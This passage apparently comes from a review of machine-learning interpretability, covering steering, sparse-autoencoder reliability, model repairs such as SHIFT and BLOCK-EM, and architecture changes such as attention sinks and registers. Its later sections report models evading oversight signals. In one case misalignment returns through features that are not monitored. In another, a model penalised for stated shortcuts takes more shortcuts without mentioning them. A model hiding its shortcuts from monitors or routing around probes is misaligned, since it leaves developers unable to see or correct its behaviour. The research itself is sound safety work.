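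### Changing "rewarded" to "penalized"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened in a case where a formula rewarding even numbers led Claude to give an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. Without the formula, Claude always gave an odd number. If Claude's knowledge of the reward caused the choice, changing the reward to a penalty should bring back odd numbers.

The researchers made the edit at the final character of the formula's closing tag, where the reward was most prominent in the descriptions. They averaged the steering direction over five descriptions of that token and repeated the procedure ten times. As predicted, the model gave odd numbers more often. It always answered with a number, so the steering had not simply made it incoherent.

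This is a better test than the couplet in one respect. The edited description of the couplet contained the word "mouse", so steering might have made that word more likely in any context. Here the edit changed only whether even numbers earned a reward or a penalty, and the model switched from even numbers to odd ones. But Šekrst and Geld's objection that steering may act like a new instruction still applies, and the original behaviour was too fragile for us to tell how far the result extends beyond this setup.

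### Labels that depend on the data or the random seed

A convincing label for a neuron can fail on different text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. The neuron seemed to represent song titles in one dataset, but two other datasets suggested two other meanings. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes such mistakes partly to looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. Developers can reduce the risk by testing a label on several kinds of text and including examples where the neuron should stay inactive.

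Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can also fail on data unlike the data used to identify them. Lee and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat data, failed to generalise to text from the web. A developer who uses a feature to monitor a chatbot that reads web pages would need to check it on both chat data and web text.

The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on the random seed, even when the training data is identical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two SAEs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,000 features, and those for the much smaller Pythia 160M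 shared 42% of 32,000. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs for Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The closest match in the second SAE responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. A clear, accurate label therefore doesn't show that a feature is a basic unit of the model's computation.

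Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often.

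Together, the unstable features also covered much the same part of the activation space in each SAE. For example, one SAE could rebuild the activation (3, 1) as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and another as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). They use different directions to describe the same two-dimensional space. A developer can therefore train several SAEs and give more weight to the features that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features and lost almost no reconstruction quality. They used a small model, though, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger SAEs.

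### When several explanations fit

Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and writes "el doctor", the masculine form. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron that makes the masculine form more likely, in a model whose training data mentions only male doctors and no other men. The neuron could represent either doctors or men, because both labels fit every training example. If it represents doctors, the model is biased, because it chooses the masculine form based on the person's profession rather than their gender.

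To tell which label is right, the developer needs to test the neuron on sentences where the two labels imply different activity, such as one about a female doctor and one about a male nurse. If the neuron is active only for the doctor, the evidence favours the first label, and if it is active only for the nurse, the second. Ablating the neuron would not distinguish the labels, because under either one, ablation should make "el" less likely.

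Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit for the minimum of several inputs differently, and the two directions of activation patching can pick out different parts of a network. A developer choosing what to remove needs to know whether the behaviour will continue without it, so a score that measures something else may mislead. Before trusting a method's ranking, the developer can remove the highest-ranked parts together and check whether the behaviour stops.

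### Three standards for an explanation

Lee and colleagues argue that developers could use interpretation to evaluate models if the claims it produced were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs yield the same mechanism and the claim still holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it describes how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried yet.

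A position paper rates four common families of methods, and none meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility and probes pass, but both get a "maybe" on the other two standards. Explanations based on attention, which show how strongly a model attends to each earlier token, fail all three. These ratings are judgements rather than experimental results.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An attention map would show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why. A developer who explains the output by that attention therefore can't tell from the map alone which change to the prompt or the network would make the model write something else, whether the same explanation would hold on other prompts, or which name the model would choose if the text mentioned two aunts.

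Kamath and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that certain attention heads, the units within an attention layer, attend to names of aunts and uncles, and that a feature on "Sally" marks it as such a name. If so, removing that feature from the information that determines where the heads attend should stop the model from copying the name. When they removed it, the model wrote generic aunt names instead.

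This claim could have been proved wrong by a test, but it passed. The researchers found similar features at work with "Aunt Mary Sue", some evidence that the explanation holds on other prompts. They did not study word order, so the explanation still can't be used to predict what happens with two aunts. They also had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated.

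Another check is whether other groups can replicate the result. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind worked together to replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs. The randomisation tests for heatmaps are a much weaker check, because they show only whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned.

### Using imperfect readouts to decide what to test

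Few of the readouts in use would pass all three standards, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still find NLAs a convenient source of hypotheses to test with methods that take more work. If one suggestion in five is right and each takes two hours to check, a developer would need about ten hours on average to find a correct one. That could be a good use of time when the alternative is to search a huge training set with no idea what to look for.

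A check should depend as little as possible on the readout that suggested the interpretation. The faulty training examples behind Claude's replies in Russian were independent evidence. The reward experiment provided less independent evidence, because the researchers computed the steering direction with the NLA's reconstructor.

A false lead can waste a developer's time, and it can also leave them with a wrong conclusion if they stop investigating too early. In the 491 case, the deception features first pointed the researchers towards an accusation that later evidence did not support, and a team with less time might have stopped there. Imperfect readouts are much less useful for showing that a model has no dangerous tendency, because if a readout misses the tendency, the developer has nothing to test.

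## How is a finding turned into a repair?

Suppose tests support the explanation that a husky classifier relies on snow. The developer can then use that explanation to change the training data, the loss, the network's features or its overall form. Adding photographs of huskies in snow would be a simple repair, but the developer may not have enough of them. Retraining a large model is also expensive and can introduce new faults. Orgad and colleagues therefore see targeted changes to a model's internals as one of the most useful things interpretation could offer, but they don't consider such changes fully practical yet.

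### Which corrections people give

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which explanations helped people repair language-processing models. People looked at an explanation and gave a correction, which the researchers used to update the model.

"Why Should I Trust You?" introduced LIME, an attribution method that blanks out parts of the input, and used it to improve a classifier of newsgroup posts. The classifier relied on words that had nothing to do with the topic. Crowdworkers saw the word scores for ten predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier generalised better after each round.

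The most common corrections concerned words and labels, with six studies using each. For example, a person might point out that a punctuation mark is irrelevant or that a training email has the wrong label. In other studies, people scored words or training examples, wrote rules, corrected the model's attention or judged its internal features. Eleven of the 15 studies used the corrections to improve the training data, four adjusted the model's parameters directly, and four changed the training process. Some studies did more than one of these.

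The developer may not be the right person to give the correction. Doctors are better judges of which parts of a medical record matter, and users of an email program can correct both a suggested category and the reasons for it. But most of the 15 studies were about text classification, where almost anyone can recognise an irrelevant word. People who can correct a translation model or a grammatical parser are harder to find. Four of the studies also used simulated people instead of real ones.

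Checking explanations one prediction at a time takes a lot of work. A single explanation of the whole model takes less, but it can hide subtle faults. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, one system that used whole-model explanations worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on the less obvious differences between reviews of different product types.

### Penalising reliance on part of the input

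Deleting a word from every training text is easy, but people's marks on an image may be imprecise, and deleting everything inside them could remove something useful. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, keep the whole image and change the loss instead. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

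*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + *λ*₂ Σⱼ *θ*ⱼ²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where *y*ₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the network gives to that class. In the second term, *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if the person has marked input *i* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient measures how much the log-probabilities would change if that input changed slightly. The last term keeps the weights *θ* small.

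Suppose a classifier computes the probability of "wolf" as *p* = *σ*(*a* · shape + *b* · snow), where *σ* turns a score into a probability. For a photograph of a wolf in snow, shape and snow are both 1. A network with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 2 relies almost entirely on snow, while one with *a* = 2.2 and *b* = 0 relies only on shape. Both give *p* = 0.9 and therefore the same usual loss, 0.105, so ordinary training does not favor either network.

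If a person has marked snow as irrelevant, the second term differs between the two networks. With two classes, the gradient for snow is *b*(1 − 2*p*), which is 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6 for the first network. Squaring this gives a penalty of 2.56*λ*₁, while the second network's penalty is zero.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about the level reached without squares.

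A person may not need to mark every image. In a toy dataset of tiny coloured images, two rules gave the right answer, one based on the corners and the other on three pixels in the top row. Without any marks, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it learn the top-row rule instead. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

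The developer also has to choose *λ*₁, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. But if that data has the same grey squares, the network with the best score may be one that relies on them. Ross and colleagues suggest raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If the penalty is far too large, the network doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

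If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the developer can train one network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train a second network to avoid them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy on clean digits. An expert still has to decide which of the networks is right for good reasons, because some later networks in the series went back to using the squares.

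The method works best when a person can mark where the fault is. Zech and colleagues found that a network could recognise the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, so a person would have to mark nearly the whole image. The penalty also uses plain gradients, which can be close to zero even for very important inputs.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

A developer can also repair a network by removing features that it computes from the input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called SHIFT. It starts with a classifier built on a language model, along with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the model's layers. The researchers estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each SAE feature to zero, and select the features with the largest effects. A person reads the texts that activate each selected feature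 and judges whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers then set the irrelevant features to zero, and may train the classifier a little more to recover any lost accuracy.

The SHIFT experiment used short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

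SHIFT found 67 influential features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Some of these, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The results on the balanced test set were:

| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
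| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column measures how often the classifier's answer agrees with the stereotype, so 50% means gender no longer helps predict the answer. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Removing the features caused most of the improvement, and the additional training used the same biased biographies as before.

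Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data, without human judgement, to choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these gave the same overall accuracy, 88.5%, but only 62.9% for the worst group. The features people chose were therefore at least as good as those chosen using labels, which SHIFT does not need. Removing 55 neurons chosen the same way gave an overall accuracy of only 75.5%. The researchers could not interpret the neurons well enough to choose them by hand, but they used the layers' outputs rather than the neurons' own activations.

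Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT works even if nobody knows in advance what the unintended signal is. The experiment only partly tests this, because the researchers judged the features themselves and already knew that gender was the problem. Someone unfamiliar with the dataset might have kept some of the 55 features. Gender is also easier to recognise than a signal such as the style of a hospital's X-ray markers.

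Better SAEs may improve the result slightly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the experiment with SAEs specialised for narrow subjects and reports a 1.7% gain in accuracy on professions.

### Correcting an intermediate concept

SHIFT depends on finding readable features in a network that has already learned its own. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead build the network so that one layer has a unit for each of a list of concepts chosen by people. The first part of the network, *g*, predicts the concepts from the input. The second part, *f*, sees only those predictions and computes the answer, *f*(*g*(*x*)). In one version, both parts train together on

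*L* = *L*_answer + *λ* Σⱼ *L*_concept *j*

A larger *λ* puts more weight on getting the concepts right.

One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network averages its scores for just two concepts, and predicts 1 for narrowing and 3 for bone spurs, giving a grade of 2. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 3 to a 0, the grade becomes 0.5.

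The bottleneck didn't make the grades worse. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by taking the corrections from the dataset's labels, so they didn't test how well a real expert would do.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck slightly reduced accuracy. The network that first predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. As before, correcting the predicted attributes improved accuracy substantially, but the experiment assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

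Correcting a concept unit helps only if the unit represents the concept it is named after. When Koh and colleagues set *λ* very low on the X-rays, training adjusted the concept units to suit the grade predictions. Replacing the units' values with the true concept values then made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. A developer should therefore check how accurately the network predicts each concept before asking experts to correct it. Even high concept accuracy, however, did not guarantee that corrections would help much.

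Bottlenecks can also reduce reliance on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training, such as forest paths, and reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck network still got 48.2% wrong. Traits such as black wings occur in several species, and so in front of several backgrounds, so a background is less useful for predicting a trait than for predicting the species.

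Correcting a concept changes the answer for only one patient, so the network may make the same mistake on the next X-ray unless someone retrains it. The method also needs concept labels for the training data. Labeling can be worth the effort, since a bottleneck network trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. But Lee and colleagues point out that experts' lists of concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets for the same task.

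### Steering and ablation during fine-tuning

Nobody could write a full list of the concepts a chatbot needs. Its developers more often want to add a skill by fine-tuning without also teaching the model an unwanted habit. In preventive steering, they add a direction *v* for the unwanted trait to the activations during training:

*h* ← *h* + *c* · *v*

Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of that trait the weights learn. In a simplified picture, suppose the training examples would push the activations 3 units along the trait's direction, *v*. If steering already supplies 2, the weights have to learn only the remaining 1. When the developer turns steering off after training, the model has 1 unit of the trait instead of 3.

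In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on data that taught either sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) or hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89–100% on these traits. The strongest steering lowered sycophancy to 28–76%, depending on the model, but hallucination stayed at 70–95%. The models remained coherent, and their scores on a general knowledge test changed little.

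The steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. With the hallucination direction, the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 61% to 22% on one model, 72% to 4% on another and 91% to 6% on the third. Much of this drop may have come from reversing the effect of the fine-tuning data, which seemed to weaken refusals. The sycophancy direction had smaller effects that differed between tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks' success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but another test showed slightly less compliance with unsafe requests.

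Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The large changes are still a good reason to test refusals after any repair of this kind, even when the target trait has improved and the general test scores look normal.

Concept ablation removes a direction during fine-tuning instead of adding one. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced it to stop a model from learning something unintended, such as a gender bias. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) applied it to models that use hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. They worried that the models would learn from templates, separators and repeated standard phrases, which can differ between hospitals.

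They trained an SAE on one layer of a medical language model and had another model label its features. A feature went on the list for removal only if three separate labelling runs all classed it as an artefact of formatting or anonymisation and as unrelated to death. During fine-tuning, Mu and Chen subtracted those features' contributions from the activations:

*h*′ = *h* − Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *f*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, *d*ⱼ is its direction, and the sum covers only the features on the list. Everything else passes through unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The layers up to this point stay fixed, and the later layers learn to predict without the removed features.

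In one setup, this raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858. As a control, Mu and Chen instead removed the same number of features related to death, which made the predictions worse, so the benefit depends on which features they remove. But all the notes came from one institution, so the experiment does not show that the repaired model would do better at another hospital, which was the original concern.

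Developers can also leave the features in place and penalise them for growing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used this to prevent emergent misalignment . They compared a misaligned model with the original and looked for SAE features that had changed. They kept 20 that passed two tests: steering with the feature made the original model misbehave, and steering the other way made the misaligned model behave better. For features that had grown, they added this penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

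penalty = average of Σᵢ max(0, *f*ᵢ,new − *f*ᵢ,old)²

If a feature has strength 0.5 in the original model and 0.8 in the new one, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the penalty. If its strength falls to 0.2, it adds nothing. For features that had shrunk, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. Adding a moderate penalty on 20 features during fine-tuning reduced this to 21%. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Training only the layers up to the one where the penalty was applied avoided most of the incoherence, and misalignment still fell to 3%. Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the bad advice was about health, law or cars, while penalising random features gave no such benefit.

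Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method prevented more misalignment than preventive steering when the models learned the narrow task equally well. The task was to give bad advice. Few developers would want a model that does this, but the test is demanding because the model has to learn to give bad advice without also learning the general misbehaviour.

### When fixing the data works as well

On the biographies, training on balanced data gave about the same accuracy as SHIFT with additional training, and slightly better results for the worst group. A developer who can collect biographies of male nurses and female professors therefore has little need for SHIFT. SHIFT is useful when such examples don't exist, or when developers haven't noticed the bias and so don't know which examples to collect.

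Cleaning the text can also be enough. When Mu and Chen deleted the artefacts from the notes before fine-tuning, the AUC in the setup described above rose to 0.855, almost the same as with concept ablation. At an earlier layer, however, cleaning gave 0.823, no better than ordinary fine-tuning (0.825), while ablation gave 0.843. On a second medical model, cleaning lowered the AUC in both setups and ablation gave mixed results. Cleaning is simple enough to try first, but the developer still needs to know what to delete, which the SAE features could help identify.

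Researchers have repaired some shortcuts without looking inside the model. Lee and colleagues describe models that were supposed to judge whether one sentence follows from another but could often answer after seeing only one of them. Some researchers responded by collecting harder examples, and others by filtering out examples that gave the answer away.

If a model has already learned a fault, further training on good examples may reduce it more than steering does. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested this on a model that handles images and text. Fine-tuning on harmless responses lowered the model's misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, a larger drop than steering achieved. That score is still high, so one round of good examples did not remove the fault.

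Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but changes their prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. Another 2025 paper with the same main title recommends the method over preventive steering as easier to use because developers only have to edit prompts.

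The repaired model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the ones used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use were also the strongest triggers for it when they appeared again. A developer who tests the model only with ordinary prompts would think the repair had worked, so the tests should also include prompts that resemble the training data.

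Changing the data can also fail. Rosser and Lee found several behaviours that persisted after the examples that seemed to teach them were removed, so a developer may have to modify the model directly.

### Using an interpretation signal as a reward

Some developers go further and use the interpretation method to score the model during training. In 2026, Goodfire used probes as rewards to train a model to hallucinate less. In a simple version, the probe estimates the probability that a statement is made up, and the developer subtracts a multiple of that probability from the reward. This is faster than checking every statement against reliable sources because the probe needs only activations that the model computes anyway.

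Years earlier, Olah and his co-authors objected that the model may learn to evade the readout. Suppose a probe reads only the first number of an activation, and the model represents the fact that it is making something up as (2, 0). Training could teach the model to stop making things up, or to represent the same information as (0, 2). In the second case, the probe would detect nothing, but later layers could use the second number just as well as the first. The developer would see the reward improve in both cases.

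Several experiments suggest that such training can work. Goodfire's reward shaping increased refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. Ross and colleagues' penalty made networks more accurate on new data, which would not have happened if the networks had merely hidden their reliance on the grey squares. *BLOCK-EM* reduced misaligned answers as well as the activity of the penalised features. In all three cases, the researchers measured the model's behaviour separately from the training signal.

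But the repair wore off when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs on the same bad advice. Misaligned answers gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered whether the SAE features had changed meaning, later layers had learned to work around the penalty, or the model had started to use other features at the same layer.

The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which is some evidence that the features' meaning had not changed. The misalignment returned even when the later layers were frozen, so the model did not need to change those layers to get around the penalty. The researchers then used activation patching. As the model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, and the misalignment disappeared. The information that caused it was therefore present at that layer, even though the penalty still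 limited the 20 chosen features.

A new search found other features at the same layer that could induce or reduce misalignment. Penalising these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower during long training. This supports the worry that a behaviour can shift to features the developer isn't monitoring, but it also suggests that penalising a wider set of features makes this harder.

*BLOCK-EM* may be a particularly difficult case because the training examples kept rewarding bad advice, and gradient descent could calculate exactly how each weight affected the penalised features. Reinforcement learning can't make that calculation when a probe supplies only a reward. The model has to produce, by chance, a response that evades the probe before training can make such responses more common. This might slow the problem down but doesn't rule it out, especially over a long training run.

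On October 13, 2026, Google described a related problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google, shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

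The case applies only partly to internal signals. A model can take the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, so hiding it this way may be easy. The model cannot omit an activation that it needs to produce the behaviour, but it may be able to represent the same information differently, as the return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* suggests. A probe that reads one fixed direction would then miss the information.

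Google counted shortcuts that the model never mentioned, so it must have had a way to identify them without relying on the written reasoning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu noticed that misalignment had returned by testing answers to prompts they had not used to choose the features. A developer who trains on a hallucination probe would need a similar independent check, such as comparing a sample of the model's statements with reliable sources throughout training. Such a check may not exist for a tendency that rarely shows in behaviour, so it would be safer to use the readout only for monitoring, not for training.

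## Has looking inside networks led to better designs?

The repairs described so far each fix one network. Developers can also use what they find inside a network to change its architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations, so that every later network with the same design benefits. Olah hoped interpretation would make this kind of deliberate design possible. Some cases exist, but they differ in whether the explanation came before the change and whether the developers needed the explanation.

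### Filter size and stride in an image classifier

In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues set a record on ImageNet with a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. The filters in their first layer were 11 by 11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) visualised the first two layers of this network. Their method keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse to show which pattern of pixels produced that activation. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, but little in between.

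The pictures for the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. For example, if the stripes on a shirt repeat every 5 pixels, a network that samples every 4 pixels catches each stripe at a slightly earlier point than the last, so the stripes seem to repeat every 20 pixels. Sampling every 2 pixels is enough to record the true pattern.

Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The aliasing disappeared, and fewer filters were inactive. The top-5 error, the share of images whose right answer is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

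The observation came before the change, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the change. The new network also had denser connections in three of its middle layers and a limit on the magnitude of its filter weights, which Zeiler and Fergus added after seeing a few filters dominate the first layer. They then enlarged the middle layers, which required no visualisation, and the error fell further, to 16.0%. A developer who tried several filter sizes and strides might well have found the same improvement.

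*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticises visualisation more generally because researchers usually rely on their own inspection to interpret the pictures. The lower error shows that Zeiler and Fergus's new design was better, but not that they were right about why.

### Why attention has to go somewhere

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers move information between tokens. At each token, an attention head gives every token so far a score *x*ⱼ. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

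*w*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

Each token also has a value, a list of numbers that the head can pass on. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, a head cannot ignore every token. Suppose a head looks for people's names, and the text so far has three tokens, none of them a name. Even if all three score −10, each gets a weight of 1/3, and the head passes on a mixture of irrelevant information.

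The model can avoid this by giving a high score to a token whose value is close to zero. If a fourth token at the start of the text scores 5 and the other three score 0, it gets 98% of the weight and the others get 0.7% each, so the head's output is almost zero.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues wanted to let a chatbot run indefinitely while keeping only recent tokens in memory, but this approach failed as soon as the first tokens were dropped. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), they reported that language models put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks.

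They measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. When Llama-2-13B read a long book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. When line breaks replaced those first four tokens, perplexity was 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning.

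The failure happens because the softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so removing the first token shifts its weight onto the others. In the example above, the weight of each remaining token would rise from 0.7% to 33%, far more than the rest of the network was trained with. The first token works well as a sink because every later token can attend to it.

Keeping the first four tokens let several models process 4 million tokens without retraining, up to 22.2 times faster than the best working alternative. The models still couldn't use the text they had discarded. The timing of the failure was already a clue that the first tokens mattered, so a developer might have tried keeping them without looking at the attention weights. But the explanation also suggested changes to the architecture. Xiao, Tian and colleagues trained a small model with an extra token at the start of every text as the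 sink. That token alone was enough for stable performance, while an ordinary model needed several initial tokens.

Another solution changes the softmax itself. In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ))

Three tokens that score −10 now get weights of about 0.00005 each, so the head's output can be close to zero. According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a version in which training sets the size of the added term. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's post and the paper on attention sinks.

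### Registers in image models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, did well on standard tests but poorly with LOST, a method that finds objects using a network's internal features. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in the background, unlike those of its predecessor, DINO.

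The spots came from outliers, the roughly 2% of patches whose activations were about ten times as large as the rest. Outliers were mostly in plain areas where neighbouring patches looked the same. Darcet and colleagues used probes to test what information the patches held. A probe could identify an ordinary patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. However, a probe could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from a single outlier, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch.

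Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was discarding the contents of uninformative patches and using the space to store information about the whole image. They therefore added a few tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches. In a network with one register, a probe on the register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, so the register had taken over the outliers' role.

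Adding registers raised DINOv2's score on one object-finding benchmark, using the LOST method, from 35.3 to 55.4, still below the older DINO's 61.9. The score of DeiT-III, another vision transformer, rose from 11.7 to 27.1, but OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

Darcet and colleagues credit the idea of extra tokens to a 2020 paper that used them as memory for translation. They contributed a reason to expect that such tokens would help image models, and a prediction about what would change inside those models.

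Later work has revised part of the explanation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to trained networks without retraining them. It also finds that one artificial token can reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers, which suggests that registers may mainly hold large activations. *ViT-5* (2026) still includes four registers by default in its updated vision transformer, and reports that they also help the network represent where things are in an image.

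### Gated attention

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, give each attention head a way to reduce its own output. If *Y* is the head's output and *X* is the layer's input at the current token, the gated output is

*Y*′ = *Y* × *σ*(*XW*)

where training sets the weights *W*, and *σ* gives a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of *Y*. If an entry of *XW* is −4, the gate multiplies the corresponding output by 0.018. A head with nothing useful to contribute no longer needs a sink.

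In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.79 to 60.82. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Gated models could also be trained at higher learning rates. In one comparison of smaller models, training at a high learning rate failed without the gate but proceeded normally with it.

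The largest difference was on long texts. When Qiu, Wang and colleagues extended the models' context length from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, the gated model scored 58.82 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.65. Before the extension, the two had scored almost equally at 32,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that attention sinks adapt poorly to the extension, but acknowledge having no rigorous explanation.

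This looks like a design derived from an understanding of attention sinks, but Qiu, Wang and colleagues describe a search. They compared more than 30 variants, with gates in five positions, and then studied why the best ones worked. Their own results suggest that removing the sink was not the main source of the improvement:

| Design | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
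| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
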